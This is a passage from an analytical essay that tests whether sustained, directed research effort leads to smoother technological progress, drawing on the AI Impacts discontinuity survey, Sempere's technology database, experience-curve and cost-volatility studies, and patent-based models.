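The most important question is how much of the effort was directed at the metric. Clancy reports an objection to the semiconductor case from Kressel, another contributor to the same OECD volume. A lot of chip research aims to improve qualities other than transistor density, such as energy use. Kressel argued that chips have therefore progressed more than transistor counts indicate, but the objection also affects the effort figure. Suppose 90% of chip research was aimed at density in 1971 and 45% in 2014. The effort directed at density would then have grown 9-fold instead of 18-fold. Nobody seems to know the real shares.

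General and directed research effort can differ greatly in agriculture. Clancy describes American agricultural research as roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, so using that total to estimate effort on corn would miss most of the 23-fold rise in research on corn seed.

A technology can be heavily researched while a particular metric is neglected. Suppose a country spends $100 million a year on corn research, with $99 million going to seeds and pests and $1 million to storage. Most of that work aims to raise yield per acre, and very little aims to reduce the share of the harvest that rots in storage. Then a small company invents a better grain bag, and storage losses halve within a year. A survey that uses total spending would count this as a jump in a heavily researched technology, and so as evidence against the claim. If the survey used directed effort instead, the same jump would be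 in a neglected metric and would support the claim.

Some directed effort also produces no visible progress. Alston and Pardey point out that pests evolve and the climate changes, so farmers need a steady supply of new varieties just to stop yields from falling. In the models they favour, a constant research budget eventually only maintains yields. A crop could therefore have a large research budget and a flat, smooth yield record, and counting it as evidence for the claim would be misleading.

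The next thing a total conceals is whether the effort came from many independent teams or from one programme, which the averaging argument depends on. A simple way to measure independence is to give each organisation its share $s_i$ of the total effort and calculate

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum s_i^2}$$

which gives the number of equal-sized organisations that would be just as concentrated. If Intel had 44% of semiconductor research in 2014 and 34 other firms split the rest equally, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be about 5, although there were 35 firms. That is probably too low as a count of research streams, since a company like Intel can run several rival projects at once. On the other hand, firms may not be independent of each other. The 2017 draft notes that research programmes often treated the doubling of transistor density as a target, and a shared target could lead rivals to the same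 ideas.

Totals also don't show when the effort took place. Suppose one field receives $100 million a year for 20 years, while another receives nothing for 18 years and then $1 billion in each of the last two. Both totals are $2 billion, but the claim implies smooth progress only in the first field.

It isn't enough to compare each year's progress with the same year's spending, because research takes time to pay off. This is Alston and Pardey's main criticism of Bloom and colleagues. The two leading models of agricultural research spread the effects of one year's spending over 35 and 50 years, with the peak many years after the work was done. In other industries, economists usually assume a stock of knowledge that grows with new research and loses a fixed share each year as old knowledge goes out of date:

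$$K_t = (1-\delta)K_{t-1} + R_{t-g}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share lost each year, often set at 15%, and $g$ is the delay before research has any effect. At that rate, if a field doubles a budget that has long been constant, its knowledge stock will be only about 56% of the way to its new level five years after the extra research starts to have an effect. This suggests measuring effort over at least the decade before a jump, and over several decades for farming.

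### How errors affect the test

Random errors in the effort measure make a real relation look weaker. Suppose that a researcher plots the volatility of many technologies against the logarithm of their effort, and that the true slope is $\beta$. If the true values of log effort have variance $V$ and the errors have variance $E$, the slope will on average come out as

$$\beta \times \frac{V}{V+E}$$

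If technologies typically differ in effort by a factor of ten and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten too, the measured slope will be only half the true slope. Errors as large as the difference between 78-fold and 18-fold would reduce the slope by a little under a third. A weak result from poor effort data is therefore not much evidence against the claim.

Guesses made after the outcome is known are more dangerous, because they can create a relation between effort and smoothness where none exists. An expert who knows that a technology jumped may infer that few people worked on it. The invented survey below has 80 technologies, half heavily researched and half neglected.

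| | Jumps among those labelled "heavily researched" | Jumps among those labelled "neglected" |
|---|---|---|
| Effort matters, all labels correct | 4 of 40 (10%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Effort matters, a quarter of labels wrong at random | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Effort doesn't matter, all labels correct | 12 of 40 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Effort doesn't matter, six labels changed in hindsight | 6 of 34 (18%) | 18 of 46 (39%) |

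In the last row, the expert has moved six heavily researched technologies into the neglected group because they jumped. The percentages are almost the same as in the second row, where effort really does matter, so nobody could use them to tell the two surveys apart.

Missing records can cause similar errors even when no one is guessing. Bloom and colleagues warn that research in early years may be underestimated because some firms that were important then have since disappeared. Performance records from those years are often sparse too, so several small improvements may look like one large one. Early technologies would then seem to have received little research and improved in jumps, whether or not they did.

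### A scoring scheme

Most of the data are rough, so broad categories would suit later comparisons better than precise figures. The scheme below scores each technology separately for each decade, including decades without a jump. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the categories for directed effort are wide enough that a fourfold error usually won't change the score.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
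| **Directed effort** (effective researchers working on the metric) | Under 10 | 10 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| **Independence** ($n_{\text{eff}}$) | Under 2 | 2 to 10 | Over 10 |
| **Steadiness** (largest change in effort within five years) | More than threefold | 1.5-fold to threefold | Less than 1.5-fold |
| **Quality of evidence** | Expert guess | Patents, production or number of firms | Spending or headcounts |

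Semiconductors in the decade to 2014 would almost certainly score 2 for directed effort, even if much of the research had other aims. They would score 1 for independence, based on the rough calculation above. An 18-fold rise over 43 years averages about 40% every five years, so they would probably score 2 for steadiness, though yearly figures could show a sharper rise.

The scores shouldn't be added together, because a huge crash programme and a small, steady field could then get the same total. If the claim is true, technologies that score 2 on each of the first three measures should have the fewest jumps. The claim doesn't clearly imply anything about technologies that score 2 for directed effort and 0 for steadiness, so those need a separate comparison. The quality score rates the evidence rather than the effort, so it is useful for checking whether a pattern remains when scores based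 on guesses are left out.

After fixing the metric and the boundary of the field, the scorer should use only evidence about effort from before the decade being checked for jumps, and should not see the graph of progress until the scores are final. Any scorer will already know the outcome of famous cases such as the atomic bomb, so two people should score those cases independently from written records, and the analysis should be run both with and without them.

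## Count jumps in surveys of many technologies

Researchers have twice counted jumps across a large number of technologies. AI Impacts measured 38 trends with some care, but chose most of them because someone suspected a jump. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who also contributed to the AI Impacts project, reviewed 50 technologies much more quickly. He took them from a list whose compilers weren't thinking about jumps. Neither survey tested the claim about effort, so their evidence on it is indirect.

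### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggested examples of large jumps. Many came from questions the group posted on Facebook and Quora, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. AI Impacts (2015) also offered between $50 and $500 for an example. The group never finished investigating around fifty of the suggestions. Its published survey has 21 case studies, which cover 38 trends because some subjects have several metrics.

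| | All discontinuities | Large and robust ones |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 14 |
| Distinct events that caused them | 63 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 (53%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

One event can be a jump on several metrics, so there are more discontinuities than events. The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the German artillery piece called the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor from 1987.

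AI Impacts found that large robust discontinuities accounted for an average of about 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in the trends that had at least one. So most progress happened outside these discontinuities, even in a sample picked for its jumps. The remaining progress was not all smooth, since it included smaller jumps, and 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point.

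The 32% figure is at best a loose upper limit on the share of all trends that have a large robust discontinuity, because the group searched for trends that had one. It could still be too low for the trends in the survey, because the researchers followed some of them for only part of their history. Grace thought jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common.

Grace also listed questions that the data might later help to answer. One, which Grace didn't try to answer, was whether trends have fewer discontinuities when more effort goes more directly into improving them or, conversely, whether jumps arise easily in "trends people don't care about".

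The spreadsheet behind the survey has two columns that seem designed for this question. One is for scoring, from 0 to 5, whether a large spike in effort caused the jump, and the other is for guessing, from 1 to 5, how much effort was directed at the metric. The researchers never completed this part of the sheet. For most of the 88 discontinuities, they filled in no more than two or three of its fifteen columns on causes, anticipation, importance and effort. They may have entered effort guesses for a few trends, but they reported no findings from them.

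Even a full set of guesses wouldn't have settled the question. The sheet has one row for each discontinuity, so it leaves out trends without any, such as the ratings of chess programs. A reader could learn how much effort preceded the jumps, but couldn't compare it with the effort behind the smooth trends.

### Features had more jumps than main purposes

The survey's best evidence on effort comes from a classification that AI Impacts made for other reasons. The researchers sorted metrics by how close they come to the point of the activity:

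- A **feature** is a desirable quality that falls well short of the purpose of most of the work, such as the size of a ship.
- A **performance proxy** roughly captures the purpose, such as the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day.
- A **value proxy** takes account of costs as well, such as the real price of books.

They also separated metrics of products, such as ships, from technical ones, such as the brightness of the most intense artificial light, and from metrics of whole industries or societies.

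Engineers presumably put less effort into a feature than into the main purpose of what they are building. If so, the claim implies that features should have more jumps. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics, and 2.0 large discontinuities compared with 0.3. The result is similar among product metrics alone, where 13 of the 16 features had at least one discontinuity, compared with two of the six performance proxies.

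These averages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because many of the trends overlap. Four trends track the tallest structures in the world under slightly different definitions, and the Empire State Building is a discontinuity in all four. Another four track the size of ships, and three track the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Those eleven trends, all for product features, contain 62 of the survey's 88 discontinuities.

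A fairer comparison merges the trends that share a subject and counts each event once:

| | Product features | All other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | 16 | 22 |
| Discontinuities per trend | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Subjects after merging | about 7 | about 12 |
| Distinct events | 48 | 15 |
| Subjects with any discontinuity | 5 | 7 |
| Subjects with a large robust discontinuity | 5 | 2 |

The numbers of subjects are approximate, because one or two subjects without jumps could go in either column.

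The difference is smaller if we count only whether a subject had any discontinuity, since five of about seven product-feature subjects did, as did seven of about twelve others. But the product-feature subjects still had many more jumps per subject, and all five with a discontinuity had a large robust one. Among the others, only explosives and superconductors did. If the label made no difference, a gap at least this wide in the share of subjects with large robust discontinuities would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because it comes from the most favourable of several comparisons that someone could make with this table.

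The AI Impacts measure also registers jumps more readily in slow-moving metrics, and some product features changed very slowly. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral in France became the tallest freestanding structure then standing, beating the old record by about two metres, or roughly 1%. Because the record had been rising so slowly, this counts as a discontinuity of 138 years.

Counting only robust discontinuities removes Beauvais and most cases like it. Twelve of the fifteen events that caused a robust discontinuity of any size were in product features. Slow growth therefore probably explains only part of the gap between 4.6 and 0.7.

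### Is "feature" a good stand-in for low effort?

The survey's own figures give some reason to doubt that jumps were frequent because a metric was only a feature. If that were the reason, technical features should have had about as many jumps as product features. But the eight technical features averaged 1.0 discontinuity each, much closer to the 0.7 average for all non-product-features than to the 4.6 for product features. Whether a metric described a product seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was a feature.

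The label also fits some metrics badly. AI Impacts seems to have classed the energy of particle accelerators as a feature, although reaching higher energies is a large part of why physicists build them. Height isn't the purpose of most buildings, but the people who set height records were often trying to set them. Shipping companies likewise competed for the Blue Riband, a title for the fastest regular passenger liner across the Atlantic.

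Grace also points out that outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of metric than in others. In an invented example, ten of 100 metrics for products such as ships and towers have a jump, and so do ten of 100 laboratory metrics. People who send in suggestions have heard of eight of the jumps in product metrics but only two of those in laboratory metrics. They also suggest four smooth metrics from each group. The survey would then find jumps in 8 of 12 product metrics (67%) and 2 of 6 laboratory metrics (33%), although the true rate is 10% in both groups.

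Product features are also easier to measure than how well a technology serves its main purpose. Old ships have recorded lengths, but nobody kept yearly figures for the total expense and misery of being treated for syphilis. Grace notes that the researchers found no discontinuities in the three value proxies but could have missed some, because the proxies were particularly hard to measure. If main purposes are generally harder to measure, a survey will find fewer jumps in them regardless of how much research effort they receive.

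The dates of the jumps are also indirect evidence. Nine events since 1900 caused robust discontinuities, and seven of them happened by 1960. The world's research effort has grown a great deal since then, so the claim would predict fewer jumps. But several of the series stop early, which leaves fewer trends in which a later jump could appear. The series for warship size ends in 1876, and the one for explosives ends with the first nuclear weapons. The measure also registers fewer jumps as trends speed up.

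### Smooth trends with heavy effort

Some trends fit the claim well. AI Impacts tracked particle accelerators on three measures: the energy of the particles, the energy available when they collide, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle approaches the speed of light. None had a discontinuity of ten years or more. Physicists and governments put decades of sustained effort into accelerators, much of it aimed at these quantities.

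The total bandwidth of transatlantic cables (the data they can carry per second) also rose without a discontinuity between 1956 and 2018. So did a broader measure, a link's bandwidth multiplied by its length, which AI Impacts tracked from 1840 to 2015. In January 2023 AI Impacts warned that its telecommunications page contained uncorrected errors, though it thought they probably didn't affect the overall conclusion. Chess programs' ratings rose so regularly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph.

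These are the survey's most useful cases for testing the claim, because people were clearly trying to improve something very close to the metric. But these metrics also improved quickly, and the survey's measure rarely registers a jump in a fast-moving trend. Separating the effects of effort and speed would require heavily researched metrics that improved slowly and neglected ones that improved quickly, and the survey has few obvious examples of either.

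### The Paris Gun

The Paris Gun is the clearest case in the survey of a jump on a metric that few people had pursued. The German army used it in 1918 to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, and its shells rose to about 42,300 metres. According to the data AI Impacts collected, the highest that any human-made object had gone before was about 17,000 metres, in 1914. (Grace's post puts the earlier record at around one mile, which must be a slip, since a balloon had reached 7,280 metres in 1803.)

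The record therefore rose by a factor of about 2.5 in four years. This was a discontinuity of 227 years compared with a linear trend since the first balloons. The AI Impacts researchers thought an exponential trend was almost as plausible, and giving it nearly half the weight reduces the figure to between 120 and 147 years, depending on the type of average used.

The gun was not much use as a weapon. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians with it. Grace suggests that engineers could perhaps have built such a gun for some time, but nobody had wanted one enough to sacrifice accuracy and firepower for it. On this account, the altitude record stayed low for lack of demand and jumped when the Germans wanted such a gun.

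This fits the claim if effort means effort directed at reaching greater altitudes. European armies had spent heavily on artillery for decades, but hardly any of that money went towards firing shells as high as possible.

The Paris Gun is limited evidence for two reasons. It was a wartime project, so it may show the effect of a surge in effort rather than of earlier neglect. A shell's altitude also depends closely on its range, which armies certainly cared about. AI Impacts has no trend for artillery range. If range jumped as much as altitude did, the gun would look more like a break in a trend that had already received much effort than a result of neglect.

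### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) worked through Wikipedia's list of histories of technology to avoid choosing technologies for their jumps. The list includes ceramics, condoms, radar, spaceflight and even perpetual motion machines. For each entry, Sempere read about the subject, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had plausibly had a discontinuity and, if so, how big it was.

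| Sempere's verdict | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Yes | 19 |
| Maybe | 13 |
| No or probably not | 18 |

Of the 32 technologies with a "yes" or a "maybe", Sempere rated the discontinuity big in 12, medium in 9 and small in 11. The 12 big ones make up 24% of the list: aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors (only a "maybe") and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR, a method of copying DNA).

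Sempere's survey gives a better idea of how common jumps are across technologies than the AI Impacts survey does, but its individual verdicts are much less reliable because they are one person's impressions. Sempere reported knowing almost nothing about a few of the fields, including chromatography and bladed weapons, and suspected that someone interested in discontinuities would tend to see too many of them.

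The metric also differs between technologies. Aluminium suddenly became cheaper, Ford suddenly became able to make cars faster, and petroleum's jump was mostly in how much of it people used. A sudden rise in use is a weak test of the claim, because people can switch quickly to a product that has been improving slowly for years.

Printing shows how much the definition of effort matters. By one estimate, in a reply to Sempere's survey, Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year before the printing press, using roughly 25,000 person-years of labour. Copying books was therefore a substantial industry. But far fewer people can have been trying to find a better way of copying them, so the field was close to neglected if effort means only work aimed at improving the technology.

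Sempere's list seems to count against the claim if research is measured by total effort. Radar, spaceflight and nuclear technology all received enormous government programmes, and Sempere lists a big discontinuity for each. Roller coasters, portable gas stoves, condoms and hearing aids must have had tiny research budgets by comparison, and all four are marked "probably not". Part of this pattern may come from uneven records, since a Wikipedia article is more likely to mention a leap in radar than one in camping stoves. Defenders of the claim can also reply that it is about sustained effort, while the big programmes arrived as surges. Still, the list suggests that neglect alone doesn't produce jumps, and most neglected technologies probably improve slowly or not at all.

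*Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (Sempere, 2020), a later version of the data, dates the first big discontinuity in each field. Excluding printing, it came 13 to 163 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for older technologies, with an average of 88 years. Sempere judged that only three of the twelve, nuclear technology, spaceflight and PCR, had their discontinuity at the beginning. If effort usually builds up as a technology matures, these dates are some evidence against expecting jumps mainly in a field's early years.

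Some of the dates are debatable, though. Sempere puts the jump in rockets at 1888, the year of the de Laval nozzle, which narrows and then widens so that gas leaves it faster than sound. Gustaf de Laval made the nozzle for steam turbines, and rocket engineers only repurposed it decades later, so 1888 is a poor guide to when rockets improved.

### How the two surveys fit together

Rick Korzekwa, one of the AI Impacts researchers, commented that Sempere's 24% and the group's 32% measure different things. AI Impacts collected suggestions, dropped the weak ones after some quick research, gathered data on the rest, and then kept the discontinuities that were large and didn't depend much on the method. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that survived the last stages. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would have become strong candidates.

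Multiplying the two gives about 8%, or 4 technologies in 50. Sempere had reached the same number by guessing that a third of the 12 big discontinuities would prove large and robust on closer study. Korzekwa found this reasonable but possibly too high.

The surveys also share eight subjects, which allows a rough check on Sempere's verdicts. Sempere rated seven of these as big discontinuities and one as a medium "maybe". AI Impacts found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. So quick judgements from encyclopedia articles gave more than twice as many big jumps as measurement did. Sempere thought AI Impacts' standard of robustness excludes some real jumps for lack of good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press, so the true number may be between three and seven.

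Korzekwa was also concerned that Sempere's categories differ in breadth. Robotics includes many technologies, while condoms are a single product. Because a broad category covers more technologies, it could contain a jump even if jumps are very rare in any one of them.

Sempere went back and sorted the list by breadth:

| | Broad fields | Narrow fields |
|---|---|---|
| Big discontinuity | 24% | 24% |
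| Medium | 29% | 10% |
| Small | 14% | 28% |
| None | 33% | 38% |

This comparison has some bearing on effort because, as Sempere pointed out, broad fields may attract more talent and money. If that extra effort made progress smoother, broad fields should have fewer big jumps, but they had the same share. Korzekwa's argument, however, implies that they should have more because they contain more technologies. The two effects could be cancelling out, or neither could exist. Sempere also suggested that breadth might matter because a 1% improvement is probably harder to achieve in aviation than in candle making.

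The percentages also come from small samples, 5 of 21 broad fields and 7 of 29 narrow ones. The true share could easily be 10% in either group and 40% in the other. The larger share of medium jumps in broad fields could also be due to chance.

### Sorting trends by plausible effort

The illustrative table below sorts some of AI Impacts' trends by how much effort people plausibly directed at the metric. The labels are rough judgements, made without spending data and with the outcomes already known. The three trends with sustained effort and no obvious surge had no discontinuities, which fits the claim. Land speed records don't fit it, because small teams of enthusiasts usually set them and they still had no discontinuity compared with a straight line through the whole series, although their growth rate changed sharply.

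| Trend | Plausible directed effort | Discontinuities |
|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerator energy | High and sustained | None |
| Transatlantic cable bandwidth, 1956–2018 | High and sustained | None |
| Chess program ratings, 1984–2018 | Moderate and sustained | None |
| Aircraft speed records, 1903–1976 | High, with surges in wartime | One, of 19 years |
| Highest superconducting temperature, to 1993 | Moderate, with a late surge | Four, the largest 140 years |
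| Explosive power per unit of weight, to 1945 | Low, then a very large surge | One, of about 7,000 years |
| Greatest altitude reached, 1783–1918 | Low | Three, of 227 to 1,693 years |
| How far a material can slow light | Low | Two, of 22 and 37 years, neither robust |
| Land speed records | Low | None |

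## Test the claim on cost and performance data

The two surveys of jumps could not separate heavy research effort from fast progress, and they recorded little about how erratic a technology was in years without a jump. Yearly cost figures are better for measuring those years. Researchers have collected them for dozens of products, from aluminium to memory chips, and each series shows how fast the technology improved and how much that rate varied from year to year. Hardly any of the series come with figures for research effort, so this evidence is also indirect.

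### Experience curves and Moore's law

Economists usually summarize falling costs in one of two ways. The older one is the experience curve, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It relates a product's unit cost, $C$, to the total number of units ever made, $Z$:

$$C = C_0 Z^{-w}$$

Every doubling of total production $Z$ lowers the cost by the same proportion, which the exponent $w$ determines. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated $w$ for 51 products. They estimated that each doubling came with a price fall of 23% for solar modules, 44% for transistors and 5% for wind turbines.

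Wright studied only how manufacturers got better at making a fixed design. Later economists applied the curve to whole industries whose products kept changing.

The second way is a generalized form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The percentage differs between technologies, and the formula doesn't include production.

Forecasts from the two laws tend to agree because total production usually grows by a steady percentage too. If it grows at rate $r$, the experience curve implies that costs fall at rate $\mu = wr$. For solar modules, $w$ is 0.38 and total production grew by 0.318 a year on a logarithmic scale. The implied yearly fall in price is therefore 0.121, the same as the fall Lafond and colleagues measured directly.

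### Cumulative production hides surges

Total production grows steadily even when yearly production doesn't. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units in its history and expects to make 100 this year, but a strike halves its output. Yearly production is 50% below plan, while the total grows by 5% instead of 10%. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for the size of this effect. If yearly production grows at an average rate $g$ with volatility $\sigma_q$, the volatility of total production is approximately

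$$\sigma_Z \approx \sigma_q \sqrt{\tanh(g/2)}$$

With 10% growth, cumulative production is only about 22% as volatile as yearly production. In the data, polystyrene's yearly production had a volatility of 0.36, but its cumulative production had a volatility of 0.15. For phthalic anhydride, a chemical used in plastics, the figures are 0.094 and 0.006.

This makes cumulative production a poor measure of whether effort was steady. Effort will seem to have risen smoothly in almost any growing industry, even one whose output doubled one year and collapsed the next.

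The smoothing does not extend to costs. Lafond and colleagues found that allowing for production removes very little of the cost volatility for most products, which suggests that erratic production is not the main reason for erratic costs. The volatility of solar module prices falls from 0.153 to 0.145, and that of DRAM (computer memory) from 0.383 to 0.380. Titanium, whose production swung sharply, is a partial exception, as its volatility falls from 0.099 to 0.075. But production of laser diodes was even more erratic, and the experience curve fits their costs worse than a simple time trend does. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a lower price can increase production as well as result from it.

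Experience curves can also look smoother than they are because people draw them on logarithmic scales that cover a very wide range. After inflation, the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. On a logarithmic chart covering that range, a sudden halving of the price takes up only about an eleventh of the height.

### Faster technologies swing more widely

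The best evidence on volatility comes from the cost data that Farmer and Lafond used to test their random-walk model. They started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data existed, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most are chemicals, and the rest include electronics, energy, household goods, food and DNA sequencing.

They tested the model by making forecasts from past dates. For each date, they took the six most recent years of costs, projected the average change forward, and compared the projection with what happened. Repeating this for every possible date gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. After they scaled the errors by each technology's volatility, the errors from all 53 technologies followed nearly the same distribution. In the model, a typical error ten years ahead is five to seven times as large as a typical error one year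 ahead.

The model matched the errors only after an adjustment for the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones. Without this adjustment, it underestimated the squared errors by about half. Some of this clustering could be an artefact, because averaging prices over a calendar year makes neighbouring years look alike.

Farmer and Lafond found trend breaks in several series, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. They also found little sign of heavy tails (an excess of extreme changes), which is some evidence against frequent large jumps in costs. But the test isn't very sensitive. Each forecast is based on only five yearly changes, so the model already predicts many large errors, and a few real jumps could go unnoticed among them.

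Their most relevant result for the claim is that technologies with faster average improvement also had higher volatility. A straight line fits the relation well, with an $R^2$ of 0.87 (a perfect fit would be 1):

$$\sigma = 0.02 + 0.76\mu$$

Chips have received huge research effort, yet their costs swing much more from year to year than the cost of aluminium. This counts against the claim if we look only at the absolute size of the swings. But a swing of 20% matters less for a technology that improves by 50% a year than for one that improves by 2%. The table, calculated from Lafond and colleagues' estimates, therefore also gives volatility as a share of average progress. Improvements are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.50 means that the cost falls by about 39% in a year.

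| Technology | Average yearly improvement | Volatility | Volatility relative to improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 0.593 | 0.314 | 53% |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.240 | 48% |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.383 | 86% |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.153 | 126% |
| Polystyrene | 0.061 | 0.086 | 141% |
| Geothermal electricity | 0.049 | 0.022 | 45% |
| Primary aluminium | 0.022 | 0.080 | 364% |

Transistor prices are three times as volatile as aluminium prices in absolute terms but far steadier relative to their trend. If the noise follows a bell curve, transistor prices should rise in about one year in 50, and aluminium prices in about two years in five. Geothermal electricity fits the claim less well, because it presumably received much less research than transistors but was just as steady relative to its trend.

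The arguments for and against the claim imply different relations between volatility and speed of improvement. If some technologies improve faster because they have more independent streams of research, averaging across streams should make volatility rise with the 0.5 power of speed. If they improve faster because each stream makes bigger gains, volatility should rise in proportion to speed, a power of 1. Farmer and Lafond fitted the relation on logarithmic scales and found a power of 0.72, with a standard error of 0.06. We would expect a value between 0.5 and 1 from a mixture of the two, or from streams whose random variation is partly shared.

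This is mild support for averaging at best. Only five of the 53 technologies (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) improved by more than 0.12 a year, so the fitted line depends heavily on them, and four of the five are electronics. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies whose improvement wasn't statistically significant. Some of these were both slow and erratic, so leaving them out makes slow technologies look steadier than they are. Swings in the price of oil or ore bias the estimated power in the opposite direction, because they affect slow technologies as much as fast ones and so make the slow ones look more erratic relative to their trend.

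The main problem is that speed of improvement doesn't measure research effort, and none of these studies compares volatility with effort directly. A better test would compare technologies that improved at the same speed and check whether the more heavily researched ones were less volatile. In Lafond and colleagues' data, eight technologies improved by about 0.10 to 0.12 a year, but their volatilities ranged from 0.055 for acrylic fibre to 0.153 for solar modules. Solar modules probably had more research behind them than acrylic fibre, which would count against the claim. But the solar figures are selling prices, which strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s.

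### Does effort set the pace?

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) argue that effort does not largely determine how fast a technology improves. Their model traces progress to inventors who combine old ideas into new ones. If they are right, we can't reasonably infer how much effort went into a technology from how fast it improved.

In the model, all technologies draw on a shared pool of ideas that grows at a rate $K$. A technology $J$ then improves at the rate

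$$K_J = \frac{A_J}{d_J}K$$

$d_J$ counts how many parts of a product are affected when a designer changes one part, including that part itself. If changing an engine's piston also affects its cooling and its crankshaft, many promising ideas will cause problems elsewhere, so engineers can use fewer of them. $A_J$ describes how strongly performance depends on the dimension that designers alter. Halving the size of a transistor gives roughly eight times as much computation per unit of volume, whereas doubling the size of a combustion engine at most doubles its power per unit of volume.

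$A_J$ and $d_J$ multiply everything that comes out of the shared pool, including its noise, so the model predicts that volatility is proportional to speed. Basnet and Magee cite Farmer and Lafond's result as confirmation. If volatility were proportional to speed, every technology would have the same relative volatility, and nothing, including effort, would make one smoother than another in that sense. The data only partly support this prediction, because the power of 0.72 is more than four standard errors below the 1 that strict proportionality requires, and the relative volatilities in the table range from 45% to 364%.

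Basnet and Magee's model also suggests a different explanation for uneven progress. In their simulations, inventors could use each basic idea only once in any combination, so five basic ideas allowed 31 combinations, while 20 allowed more than a million. When the simulations started with five ideas and new ones arrived slowly, progress repeatedly stalled until science supplied another, and it averaged 0.039 a year. When they started with 20, progress was smooth and averaged about 0.12 a year. A neglected technology could resemble the first case and an established one the second. But smooth progress in these simulations depends on the supply of basic ideas, and hiring more engineers to recombine the same five would only use up the combinations sooner.

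Effort still has an easily overlooked role in the model. Basnet and Magee assume that inventors try to combine every existing idea in every period, so the number of attempts rises as the pool of ideas grows. They acknowledge that exponential progress would stop without this growing effort. They conclude that total effort across society improves all technologies together, while differences in effort between technologies explain little about which ones improve fastest.

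Basnet and Magee base the second half of that conclusion on *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015), which compared 28 technological fields and measured effort in each by counting its US patents from 1976 to mid-2013. Basnet and Magee report that these counts did not correlate with the fields' rates of improvement.

The support for this finding is thin:

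- A patent count is a rough measure of effort, for the reasons that apply to any patent data, and it also depends on how broadly the researchers define a field. Splitting a field in two halves its count without changing what any engineer does.
- With 28 fields, even a true correlation of 0.37 would fail to reach the usual standard of statistical significance about half the time.
- One total for 37 years can't show whether a field sped up when its effort rose.
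- Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the graph that includes the patent counts and revised one correlation to 0.38 ($p = 0.043$), without specifying which of the graph's three measures it describes. None of the eight regression models in the corrected table includes the patent count.

Research effort and speed of improvement could be uncorrelated across fields even if effort mattered a great deal. For example, an easy field with 100 researchers and a hard one with 1,000 might both improve by 10% a year, yet either might slow down if it lost half its researchers. Semiconductors are probably a real example, since the pace of Moore's law stayed roughly constant only while research effort rose 18-fold.

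Singh and colleagues also found no correlation, across all technologies, between a field's number of patents and its rate of improvement. But they estimated the rates of improvement from patent data as well, so their result isn't an independent check.

Evidence for the model's alternative to effort, interactions between a product's parts, is somewhat stronger. In a second paper, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), Basnet and Magee estimated these interactions from the text of patents in 27 fields. Fields with fewer interactions improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56 ($p = 0.002$). That accounts for about 31% of the variation in speed, so effort and other causes could explain much of the rest. Magee co-authored all of these studies of patents and improvement rates, and several of them use the same performance data. According to *Functional performance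 improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, the researchers searched reputable sources for long data series on as many technologies as they could find.

The effort finding, if true, doesn't refute the claim, which is about how evenly progress arrives, not how fast. A hundred teams could together produce the same average gain as ten, but more evenly. But the finding would make the relation between speed and volatility almost irrelevant to the claim, because a fast-improving technology would no longer be likely to be heavily researched.

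### Steps in electronic components

Performance data are less smooth than the cost data. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies from four markets, Sood and Tellis found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement between them. Many textbooks would have predicted a single S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for steps on a much larger scale, using 1,739,040 product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. Their main analysis covers 29 hand-picked capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they found the value that only the best 1% of products beat, and they tracked the highest such value to date. They counted an "advance" whenever that high rose by more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale,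 or about 26%.

Advances in consecutive years counted as a single episode. Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted one observed year. In the 73 cases where M'Hamdi and Jeong also had data for the two years after an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the three-year gain. The share of single-year episodes hardly depends on the threshold. It stays between 72% and 83% for thresholds from 1.12-fold to 2-fold, and at 2.5-fold all 18 remaining episodes lasted one year.

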